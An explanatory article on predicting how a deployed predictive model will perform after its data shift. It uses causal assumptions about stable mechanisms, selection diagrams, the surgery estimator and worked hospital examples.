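# Predicting how a model will perform after its data change, assuming stable causes

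## What is being predicted, and why a test score goes out of date

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to guess something not yet known, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a borrower will default. Its developers test it on labelled data, which are records that include the true outcome. These records come from particular people, places and years, called the source population. Hospitals and banks then apply the model, often for years, to a target population that differs from the source in date, place or make-up. One family of methods for predicting how well the model will perform on the target population relies on a causal premise called the stability assumption. It holds that some of the processes that generate the data stay the same while others change, and that old test results remain informative about the part that stayed the same.

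A model can stay in use long after it was tested. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, point out that doctors still use risk scores published between 1995 and 2008. But researchers tend to pool all the years of a study and test on a random share of the patients, so the test patients come from the same years as the training patients. None of 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account in its evaluation. Using six sources of medical data, Zhou and colleagues trained models only on data up to a given date and tested them on later years. The random-split score was usually higher than the score any model available at that date achieved. The performance of several cancer-survival models dropped sharply around 2003, when the American cancer registries removed a set of codes for the extent of the tumour,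 while models for intensive-care and liver-transplant patients held fairly steady.

Outside medicine, *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. On the paper's own five datasets, performance fell by 20% on average between the training years and later ones. The paper included only datasets with a substantial drop, so this figure shows how bad decay can be but not how common it is.

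### Expected loss and the two-group example

Call the model f, and suppose that nobody retrains it. For each case it takes inputs X (age, blood pressure, a scan) and returns a prediction f(X), which someone can later compare with the outcome Y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the mistake; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average of that number over all the cases that a distribution P can produce, each weighted by its probability:

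R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P.

With the 0–1 loss, accuracy is one minus the expected loss. The expected loss R(f, P) can't be computed directly because P is unknown. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes the standard remedy, which is to average the loss over a sample. Theorems bound how far this average can be from the true value, but they require the sample and the later cases to come independently from the same distribution. If later cases come from another distribution Q, the old score is still a good estimate of R(f, P), but the expected loss on those cases is R(f, Q), a different number that a larger test set from P does not help estimate.

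For example, a hospital model that flags patients with a disease is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. In the source population, 20% of patients are older, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. By year 4, 60% are older. If accuracy within each group holds, overall accuracy is now 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%. It has fallen eight percentage points because the share of older patients has grown, even though the model does as well as before in each group.

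Now suppose that accuracy among the older patients has also fallen, to 60%. Overall accuracy in year 4 is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%. An evaluator who has the old test results and the new age figures will predict 78% in both cases. In the second case, the prediction is six points too high, entirely because the stability assumption is false.

That assumption is slightly stronger than it seems. Accuracy within a group will hold if the disease relates to the inputs as it did before and the mix of other inputs inside the group is also unchanged. Suppose "older" covers everyone over 65, and the typical older patient used to be 70 but is 85 in year 4. Accuracy in the group can then fall even though the risk at any given age has not changed.

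### Performance over several years

A model used for years has a different expected loss each year. Write P₀ for the source distribution, Pₜ for the distribution in period t, and Rₜ for the expected loss R(f, Pₜ). Long-run performance can mean either the path R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ or the average over a stated horizon of n periods, (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n. Yao and colleagues report such an average over future periods, along with the worst single period. The average weights every period equally, whereas an average per patient gives more weight to later years when the number of cases grows.

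In the example, suppose the share of older patients rises by ten percentage points a year while accuracy within each group stays the same. Overall accuracy is then 84%, 82%, 80% and 78% over four years, an average of 81%. The average would mislead a hospital that requires at least 80% accuracy at all times, because the model falls below 80% in year 4.

In real data, performance changes less smoothly. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission*, trained a model to predict which patients at an emergency department in Western Australia would need a bed. They used the department's records from 2016 and 2017, then left the model unchanged and tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.875 and stayed between 0.844 and 0.887.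 The daily error in the predicted number of beds averaged 7.42, against 0.04 in the training period, and ranged from 0.47 in the best quarter to 13.1 in the worst. A bed manager who had planned for an error of seven would at times have been badly short. The worst deterioration came in the first quarter of 2022, when the state had its first major Covid-19 wave. The choice of measure also matters, because the model looks healthy throughout if it is judged by AUROC alone.

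For lenders, how much a model's performance changes from year to year may matter as much as how well it performs overall. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, therefore summarise yearly results on 1.35 million loans by the average size of the year-to-year change, which neither the average result nor the worst year shows.

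*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) notes that accuracy can fall without the model having gone wrong, because later data may be harder. To account for this, it divides the old model's accuracy in a later period by that of a model trained on that period. In American school portraits, where the task is to tell boys from girls, the two classes overlap more over the decades, so a newly trained model also has a harder task. The fall from 86% to 78% in the hospital could be entirely due to harder data. If the disease is harder to recognise in older people, retraining may recover little of the lost accuracy. Whatever the cause, someone predicting the old model's accuracy still needs the 78% figure.

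### Three ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the source and in the target. A joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Both equations hold for any data whatever. They become useful when a change leaves one of the factors alone.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. This is covariate shift if there are more 70-year-olds than before but a 70-year-old with a given history still has the same risk.

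Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. For example, a larger share of people in a waiting room have flu in winter, but flu causes fever and cough at the same rates as in summer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

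In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now go with a different outcome. Much of the literature calls this concept shift or concept drift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system that uses one region's word will be wrong in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meaning of job titles change in the same way over time. In the hospital, a new treatment that alters who falls ill among otherwise similar older patients could lower accuracy in that group from 70% to 60%.

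Covariate shift and label shift generally cannot both hold. Suppose that 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have the disease, and that these rates stay the same while the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. The frequency of the disease then rises from 14% to 22%, and the share of sick patients who are older rises from 43% to 82%. P(X|Y) has changed although P(Y|X) has not, so a method that assumes label shift would be relying on a false assumption. A real change may also not fit any of the three definitions exactly. Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts more common than not in healthcare.

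When labels from both populations exist, an analyst can ask how much of a loss belongs to each kind of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this for a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The answer depends on which shift is applied first. In the hospital, accuracy falls 14 points, from 86% to 72%. If the age mix changes first, ageing accounts for eight points and the decline in accuracy among older patients for six. If that decline comes first, it accounts for only two points, because older patients are still few, and ageing accounts for twelve. Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new error rates on a shared population, which gives most weight to the kinds of case that are common in both places. Their formula gives a shared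 population here that is 64% younger and 36% older, so the decline among older patients accounts for 3.6 points and ageing for 10.4. This is a reasonable convention, though other shared populations would give somewhat different figures.

### Mechanisms, and why some may stay fixed

The three kinds of shift are statistical descriptions, and the same description can fit several causes. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that works at one hospital and fails at another. Because the inputs have a different distribution at the second hospital, investigators treat the problem as covariate shift and reweight the data, but performance hardly improves. The actual cause is that the hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have recalibrated the measurements. One has to know what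 caused the change to know which parts of the old data still apply.

A mechanism is the process, including its random part, that produces a variable from its direct causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write it as the distribution of a variable given its direct causes, and the joint distribution of all variables is the product of their mechanisms. In their weather station example, altitude influences temperature, so the natural split is P(altitude) P(temperature|altitude). Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, but air cools with height by the same physics in both, so P(temperature|altitude) should carry over from one country to the other. Neither factor carries over in the reverse split, P(temperature) P(altitude|temperature). The causal factors correspond to separate physical processes, so someone can move a station uphill without altering how air cools. *Towards Causal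 Representation Learning* (2021) traces the idea that one mechanism can change without changing the others to early work by Haavelmo and Herbert Simon.

So the direction of cause and effect affects which of the two splits an evaluator should use. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) treats a change in the mix of patients as a change in the distribution of the cause. In prognosis, the inputs (age, cholesterol) usually cause the outcome (a later heart attack), so P(Y|X) should stay the same. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so P(X|Y) should stay the same. A third possibility is that a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable, influences both X and Y. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the number of smokers changes and nobody records smoking, an evaluator can't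 rely on either conditional distribution to stay the same.

How far to rely on any of this is an empirical question. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesize that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few mechanisms, but they present this only as a hypothesis. Calling something a mechanism does not guarantee that it will last, since doctors change treatments and registries change their codes. Using the model can also cause change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts population ageing, which would happen without any model, with a triage system that alters which patients arrive. An evaluator therefore has to specify which mechanisms are assumed to be stable. One way to record this is a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for the mechanisms that may differ.

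### What the evaluator has to work with

How performance can be predicted depends on which data from the target population are available. Often there are inputs but no outcomes yet. For a model that predicts five-year cancer survival, like those in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the outcomes for this year's patients will not be known for five years. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, which is to track changes in the inputs, and notes that detecting a shift does not show how it has affected the model's performance. The shift may come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. In the hospital example, an evaluator in year 4 can count the older patients, find that they make up 60%, and predict a score of 78%. If the true score is 72% because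 the disease now relates differently to the same inputs, there may be no sign of this in the unlabelled records.

Before deployment there may be no target data, so the evaluator has to assume what the target will look like, or allow for a range. If the older group's share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy will be between 78% and 86%. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) observe in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that collecting new data for every possible future is often too expensive and sometimes impossible. A lender, for example, cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending to test a model. The paper also notes that emergency department records cannot support a reliable estimate for an intensive-care unit, because some things that happen there never happen in an emergency department.

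The third situation is the easiest, because the evaluator has some target labels or can pay for them. There may be enough to test a model but too few to train a new one, as Cai and colleagues suppose for Maryland. The evaluator can then use direct validation, which means measuring performance on labelled target data. Even a small sample can show that the stability assumption is false. If nothing has changed among older patients, the hospital model should be right about 70 times in a sample of a hundred of them from year 4. Chance alone would bring the count down to 60 or fewer about one time in fifty.

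## Stating which mechanisms are assumed to stay the same

The evaluator who predicted 78% accuracy for the hospital in year 4 assumed that nothing relevant had changed except the age mix. Four steps make that assumption explicit enough for a colleague to dispute. First, the evaluator lists the relevant variables, including unrecorded ones. Second, they draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly causes. Third, they mark every mechanism that may differ between source and target. Fourth, they use the marked graph to determine which conditional distributions carry over. The first three steps require knowledge of the subject, while the fourth follows a fixed rule.

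Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the method for the related problem of transferring an experiment's result from one population to another. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalisation and seldom state the assumptions that would let a result carry over. One reason they give is that stating an assumption attracts criticism.

### Structural causal models and selection diagrams

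A structural causal model has four parts: the observed variables, the background factors that the model leaves unexplained, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. A small model of the hospital could be:

age = f₁(U₁)
disease = f₂(age, U₂)
test result = f₃(disease, U₃)

Here U₂ stands for everything apart from age that affects whether a patient has the disease, such as genes and luck. The mechanism for the disease is the function f₂ together with the distribution of U₂. The evaluator only needs to know which variables go into each function, not what the function looks like. That information gives the causal graph, age → disease → test result. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Here, the lack of an arrow from age to test result means that age makes no difference to the result among patients who have the disease, or among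 those who don't.

If one background factor enters the functions that determine two variables, it is a hidden confounder, and the graph needs an extra node for it with an arrow to each variable.

To turn the graph into a selection diagram, the evaluator adds a node S for the population, with one value for the source and another for the target. The evaluator then draws an arrow from S to every variable whose function or background factors may differ between the two populations. For the ageing hospital, S points to age. If the laboratory has also bought new equipment, S points to the test result as well. Where there is no arrow from S to a variable, the evaluator is assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. If S points to every variable, the evaluator has not assumed that any mechanism stays the same, and the old data are of no use for the target.

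When there are several source populations, each needs its own selection nodes to mark the mechanisms that may differ from the target's. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) combines these nodes in one diagram and assumes that they are independent of one another. If hospital A uses the same laboratory methods as the target and hospital B has the same mix of patients, an evaluator can take one mechanism from each.

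A quantity is transportable if all causal models that fit the diagram, the source data and any target data give it the same value. Pearl and Bareinboim define the term for treatment effects. For someone judging a predictive model, the quantity of interest is the model's expected loss in the target population.

### Reading the diagram

P(Y|X) is the same in both populations if S gives no further information about Y once X is known. A rule called d-separation can be used to tell when this must be true. Applying it means checking how the arrows meet at each node on every path between S and Y, where a path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point.

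In a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, A and C are generally related, but knowing B removes the relation. If age affects a test result only through the disease, age doesn't help predict the result once we know the disease status.

In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent until someone learns B. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coins. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees heads on one, knows that the other is tails. Learning about an effect of B also makes A and C dependent, because it gives information about B.

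The rule follows from these patterns. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork node in the set, or a collider that is outside the set and has no descendant in it. When the set blocks all paths between two variables, they are independent in every model with that graph. If a path stays open, they may be dependent, though the influences could cancel in a particular model. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025) explain the rule in *D-separation for applied researchers*.

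In the hospital diagram S → age → disease → test result, the only path from S to the disease runs through age. A model that uses both age and the test result blocks this path by conditioning on age, so P(disease | age, test) stays the same. A model that uses the test result alone leaves the path open, so the probability of disease given a positive result may change in year 4, because the disease is then more common among the patients who take the test.

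### Three small graphs

Suppose that the environment affects only X, so that the diagram is S → X → Y. Knowing X blocks the path, P(Y|X) carries over, and the result is covariate shift. P(X|Y) does not carry over, since S points directly at X. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, write the expected loss in the target, P*, for this case. With discrete variables it is

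R(f, P*) = Σₓ P*(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

Unlabelled target records supply P*(x), and the labelled source data supply P(y|x). The expected loss is therefore transportable if every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. The hospital calculation that gave 78% is a coarse version of this sum, with two age groups in place of x.

If the environment affects only Y, the diagram is X → Y ← S. P(Y|X) may change, and so may P(X|Y), because Y is a collider and conditioning on it makes S and X dependent. Only P(X) is guaranteed to stay the same, so this kind of change can't be detected from unlabelled records.

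Whether P(X|Y) stays the same depends on the direction of the arrow between X and Y. If the disease causes the symptoms, the diagram is S → Y → X, and conditioning on Y blocks the path from S to X. P(X|Y) then stays the same, and this case is called label shift. Two evaluators who both mark Y as the mechanism that changes will reach opposite conclusions about P(X|Y) if they disagree about whether Y causes X or X causes Y.

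In the remaining graph, the environment S affects a hidden common cause H of X and Y (S → H, H → X, H → Y). The path S → H → Y stays open when X is known, and S → H → X stays open when Y is known. None of P(Y | X), P(X | Y), P(X) and P(Y) is therefore guaranteed to stay the same across environments. Adding an arrow from X to Y would not change this, because H would still connect S to both variables.

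Invented figures for smoking, yellow fingers and lung cancer show how large the changes can be. Suppose that half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer, and that yellow fingers have no effect on cancer. These rates stay the same, but the share of smokers falls from 40% in the source to 10% in the target. Among people with yellow fingers, the share who smoke then falls from 87% to 53%, and the cancer rate falls from 8.8% to 5.7%. Among people with cancer, the share with yellow fingers falls from 44% to 29%. Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed, although the effects of smoking have not. Recording smoking would solve the problem, because the cancer risk given both smoking status and finger colour is stable.

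### Three classifiers

Using only the causes of the outcome as inputs is not always best, though these graphs may suggest it. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct an example in which a different choice does much better. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) makes a more limited claim, that a model for Alzheimer's disease with a single input is more likely to hold up elsewhere if the input is a cause of the disease than if it is a consequence.

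Every variable is 0 or 1. The outcome Y has ten observed causes and one hidden cause U, and Y equals 1 when an odd number of these eleven are 1. U is 1 with probability 20% in every population. Each observed cause is 1 with probability 10% in the first source population, 50% in the second and 70% in the target. W is a copy of U that noise reverses with probability 1% in the first source population, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. Z copies Y with probability 90% and otherwise copies W, and this mechanism is the same in every population. In the selection diagram, S points to the ten observed causes and to W, but not to Y or Z.

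The error rates follow from these probabilities.

| Inputs used | Wrong when | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | noise reverses W | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Ten causes only | U is 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | Z copies W, and W differs from Y | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

The classifier that takes W as an input treats W as if it were U and checks whether the total is odd, so it is wrong exactly when noise has flipped W. The classifier that uses only the ten causes behaves as if U were always 0, so it is wrong 20% of the time.

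The classifier in the last row predicts that Y equals Z, so it can be wrong only in the 10% of cases where Z copies W. U enters both W and Y, so it doesn't affect whether they differ. They differ if noise has reversed W or an odd number of the ten causes are 1, but not both. When each cause is 1 with probability p, the chance of an odd number is (1 − (1 − 2p)¹⁰)/2, which is 44.6% in the first source and practically 50% in the other two populations. With the noise included, W differs from Y in 44.7%, 50% and 50% of cases. The error rates in the table are a tenth of these percentages. The table that Jalaldoust and colleagues print differs from these error rates by up to two percentage points.

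An evaluator who chose by source error would pick the classifier that uses W, which does no better than a coin toss in the target. The classifier that relies on causes is stable, but it is wrong four times as often as the one that relies on Z, an effect of the outcome. Z is like a diagnostic test that works the same way in every hospital. As long as it does, the error of the classifier that relies on Z cannot exceed 10%, whatever happens to the causes or to W. If S also pointed to Z, that limit would no longer be guaranteed.

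The example also shows a limit of d-separation. P(Y|Z) fails the test because S is connected to Y through the ten causes, which this classifier does not use. The classifier's error still stays low because the mechanism that produces Z is stable. A search limited to inputs that make P(Y|inputs) stable would have missed this classifier, the best of the three.

### The surgery estimator

Stable mechanisms can be useful even when no set of inputs gives a stable conditional distribution. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, causes cancer and also leads to aspirin prescriptions, because smokers have more heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so S points to aspirin.

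Including aspirin use as an input opens the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, because aspirin is a collider on that path. Using chest pain alone opens the same path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable option is to use no inputs and give every patient the average risk.

Two parts of the model, P(cancer) and P(pain | cancer, aspirin), still carry over. The surgery estimator multiplies them, once for "cancer" and once for "no cancer", and rescales the two products to add up to one. The result is the risk patients would have if somebody had assigned aspirin from outside, regardless of smoking. In the graph, this amounts to cutting every arrow into aspirin, including the one from S, hence the name "surgery".

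Some invented numbers show what this gains and what it costs. Let 30% of patients smoke, and let 24% of smokers and 4% of the others have cancer, which is 10% overall. Among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without have chest pain. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the surgery estimate is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

The true risk for such a patient depends on who gets aspirin. At a hospital that gives it to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, the risk is 54%, because taking aspirin there is a sign of smoking. At a hospital that gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, the risk is 27%. A conventional model trained at the first hospital would predict 54% at the second, twice the true risk. The surgery estimate is 40% at both, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. It avoids the conventional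 model's large error by not treating aspirin as a sign of smoking, even though that was valid where the model was trained.

In general, the algorithm tries every subset of the remaining inputs and checks whether the source data determine the corresponding "surgical" distribution. Of those that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any estimator it returns is stable, and that it fails only if no stable estimator of this type exists. It also works when the frequency of cancer may change, by dropping P(cancer) and using P(pain | cancer, aspirin) alone.

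Their simulation of the aspirin example shows the same trade-off. Ordinary regression had the lowest error in environments close to the training data, but its error grew quickly as prescribing habits moved away from those in training, while the surgery estimator's error barely changed. Results on real data were mixed. The task was to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in a season left out of training, using a graph that the researchers had only hypothesised. The surgery estimator had the lowest mean squared error of four methods in three of eight tests. In the third season, its error was lower than ordinary regression's in the first year (29.9 versus 32.2) but higher in the second (54.8 versus 47.7).

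Predicting performance takes more than a stable formula. The 40% in the example stays the same, but its distance from the truth varies between hospitals, so the error rate still depends on the hospital.

### Where the graph comes from

All of this assumes that the graph is correct. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how its graph was made. The researchers drew a first graph from causal relationships reported in the medical literature. A graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known, and they tested these implications on the records of 1,737 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Where the tests failed, they used the results and their own expertise to add 13 arrows. Some violations remained that they could not explain.

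When Fehr and colleagues fitted equations to the finished causal graph, greater age appeared to lower the chance of cognitive impairment, contrary to what doctors know. They think this probably happened because the study had enrolled only older people. Fehr and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a causal graph from data, though data can provide evidence against one, and they advise assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is evidence for leaving it out.

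Placing the marks for S is even harder. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a treatment trial in Los Angeles to New York. Age affects how people respond, but neither city's study recorded it. Both recorded language skill, which is related to age but has no effect of its own, and skill levels differ between the cities. The average effect found in Los Angeles applies unchanged if the skill levels differ because New Yorkers learn languages younger and the cities have the same age distribution. It may not apply if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that the method needs someone who already knows, at least roughly, where the populations differ.

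Experts usually supply this knowledge, but not always well. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about software for causal analysis, reports that domain experts often struggle to decide which factors belong in a graph, and that some confuse correlation with causation. Experts may also disagree with each other. The closest available figure is for people who code verbal explanations, not experts who draw graphs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, reports that when one coder finds a causal link between two factors, a second coder finds it 77% of the time. If experts agreed at that rate, independently for each arrow, a second expert would reproduce all five arrows of the aspirin diagram about 27% of the time.

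Adding a single arrow from S can change which predictions are possible. Suppose a second expert believes that hospitals also differ in how they record chest pain. S then points to chest pain as well, so P(pain | cancer, aspirin) no longer carries over, and only the average risk can still be predicted. A third expert who thinks that cancer rates differ too would rule out even that. For the ageing hospital, an evaluator who marks only age as changed predicts 78%, while one who also marks the disease mechanism cannot give a single figure.

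Adding an arrow to a causal graph never creates a new guarantee. A cautious evaluator can therefore draw every arrow that any expert proposes, as long as this produces no loops, and rely only on what still carries over, though this is often very little. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) instead proposes asking many experts about individual pairs of variables and looking for the graph that best fits their answers. That should even out individual mistakes, but it would not correct one that most of the experts share.

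In medicine, methods of this kind remain rare. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2026, preprint 2024), Ploddi, Martin and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2023 for ways of developing clinical models that hold up in new populations. They kept 18 of 1,761 articles and counted seven studies that rely on causal knowledge, including selection diagrams and the surgery estimator. These causal methods all require researchers to know, before building the model, which relations are stable. The reviewers call for comparisons of all the methods reviewed on simulated and real data.

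Recent theory allows more than a yes-or-no answer about whether a causal effect carries over to the target. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, look for a single map that turns the whole source model into the target model, changing only the mechanisms that may differ. If such a map exists, the answers to all questions about the effects of interventions carry over. If not, the best approximate map still gives an interval for each answer, even without target data, but the analyst has to state how much the mechanisms marked as different may change, which an ordinary selection diagram doesn't specify. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the analyst had allowed for a large enough change. The method covers the effects of interventions, not the accuracy of a predictive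 model, for which other methods give bounds. It also still assumes that source and target share one known graph and that the analyst knows which mechanisms differ.

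## Which performance measures stay constant under which change

Whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs also determines which performance measures should stay constant when the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam worked this out in a paper first circulated in 2024 and revised in 2025. If the inputs cause the outcome, as in most prognosis, calibration should stay constant while discrimination can change. If the outcome causes the inputs, as in most diagnosis, discrimination should stay constant while calibration changes.

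### The measures

Suppose a model gives each person a risk f(X) between 0 and 1, and a doctor flags everyone whose risk is above a threshold τ. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the doctor flags, P(f(X) > τ | Y = 1). Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the doctor does not flag, P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y = 0). A higher threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The ROC curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds, and the AUC, or C statistic, is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random person without it.

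The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every prediction would leave it unchanged, even though the risks would be badly wrong. That is why *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects that the AUC does not measure calibration at all.

A model is perfectly calibrated if 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, and the same holds for every other predicted risk. The integrated calibration index measures miscalibration as the average gap between predicted and actual risk.

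### The two proofs

In prognosis, if P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not, the model's error in the risk at any input x is the same in source and target. This error is |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|, and neither term depends on the population. If the error is zero for every x in the source, and the target contains no new kinds of case, its average in the target is also zero, whatever the new mix of cases.

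The proof assumes that the model predicts the correct risk at every x, which is a stricter condition than the usual definition of calibration. A model that gives everybody the average risk meets the usual definition, but its predictions are wrong once the average changes. An imperfect model can also become worse calibrated on average. If its predicted risks are exact for younger people and five percentage points off for older people, the average gap rises from one point when 20% are older to four points when 80% are.

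In diagnosis, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. Sensitivity depends only on the inputs of people who have the disease, and specificity only on the inputs of people who don't. Both therefore stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUC, as long as each population includes people with and without the disease.

Calibration changes because a patient's odds of disease are the odds before any test multiplied by a factor that depends on the test result. When the disease becomes more common, everyone's odds rise by the same proportion, but the model still uses the old odds.

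Two invented examples show the size of these effects. In the first, a model predicts heart attacks from age alone, giving younger people a risk of 5% and older people 25%. Both figures are correct, and a doctor flags the older people. Older people make up 20% of patients in a general practice and 80% in a clinic. In the second, a test for an infection has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the share of infected patients rises from 10% to 30%. The model converts each test result into the risk that was correct when 10% of patients were infected.

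| Measure | Heart attack: 20% → 80% older | Infection: 10% → 30% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | exact in both | after a positive test, model gives 47%; true risk rises from 47% to 77% |
| Sensitivity | 56% → 95% | 80% in both |
| Specificity | 84% → 24% | 90% in both |
| AUC | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.85 in both |
| Accuracy | 81% → 39% | 89% → 87% |
| Mean squared error | 0.076 → 0.160 | 0.062 → 0.140 |

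Label shift leaves the AUC unchanged (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025), so a real difference in AUC between two populations rules out pure label shift, although an unchanged AUC does not prove it.

### Accuracy and mean squared error

Accuracy and mean squared error generally change when either P(X) or P(Y) changes. Both measures are averages over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and either change alters the weights in those averages.

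For a diagnostic test, *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the formula

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence).

Accuracy therefore stays constant only if sensitivity and specificity are equal. Ordinary accuracy describes a single prevalence, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proves that the AUC can be written as accuracy averaged across different prevalences.

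In prognosis, accuracy changes with the mix of easy and hard cases, as it did in the ageing hospital. So does mean squared error, the average of (f(X) − Y)². Among people with a correctly predicted risk p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a risk of 5% and 0.1875 at 25%. The error in the heart attack example doubles because more people have a risk nearer to 50%, where outcomes are harder to predict, even though the model's risks are as correct as before. An evaluator who needs the new accuracy has to estimate it, for example by reweighting the source errors.

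### The simulation

Van Amsterdam illustrated the theorems with artificial data for three settings: screening, general practice and hospital care. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of people in these settings have the disease, respectively. The single input follows a bell curve centred on 0 in healthy people and on 1 in sick people, which gives an AUC of 0.76 in all three settings. An input of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so a person with that input has a risk equal to the prevalence in their setting. A model trained in screening would give a hospital patient with that input a risk of 20%, although the true risk is 50%.

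In the prognostic version, the input determines each person's true risk, and the settings differ in how these risks are distributed. Calibration holds across settings, but the chosen distributions imply an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. Van Amsterdam describes the hospital as the setting with the highest prevalence, yet the average risk is 33% in both general practice and hospital. The AUC differs between those two settings only because hospital patients have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank.

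Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose that an input is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in people with and without the condition, and that each extra unit adds β to the log odds. Then AUC = Φ(σβ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If β is 0.08 per year of age, the AUC is 0.61 when σ is five years and 0.71 when it is ten. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports the same tendency in real data, where the AUC of a model for coronary heart disease rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

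### The test on published models

For an empirical test, van Amsterdam used a public registry of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. It contained 1,170 validations, covering 342 models, for which the AUC was available from both the original study (AUC₀) and the validation (AUC₁). The relative change is

δ = (AUC₁ − AUC₀) / (AUC₀ − 0.5),

so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of 50%. If the theory holds and prognostic models really predict from causes and diagnostic models from effects, δ should vary more among the prognostic ones. Its variance was about 8.2 times as large, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.41 to 15.10. In standard deviations, that is roughly 39% against 14%.

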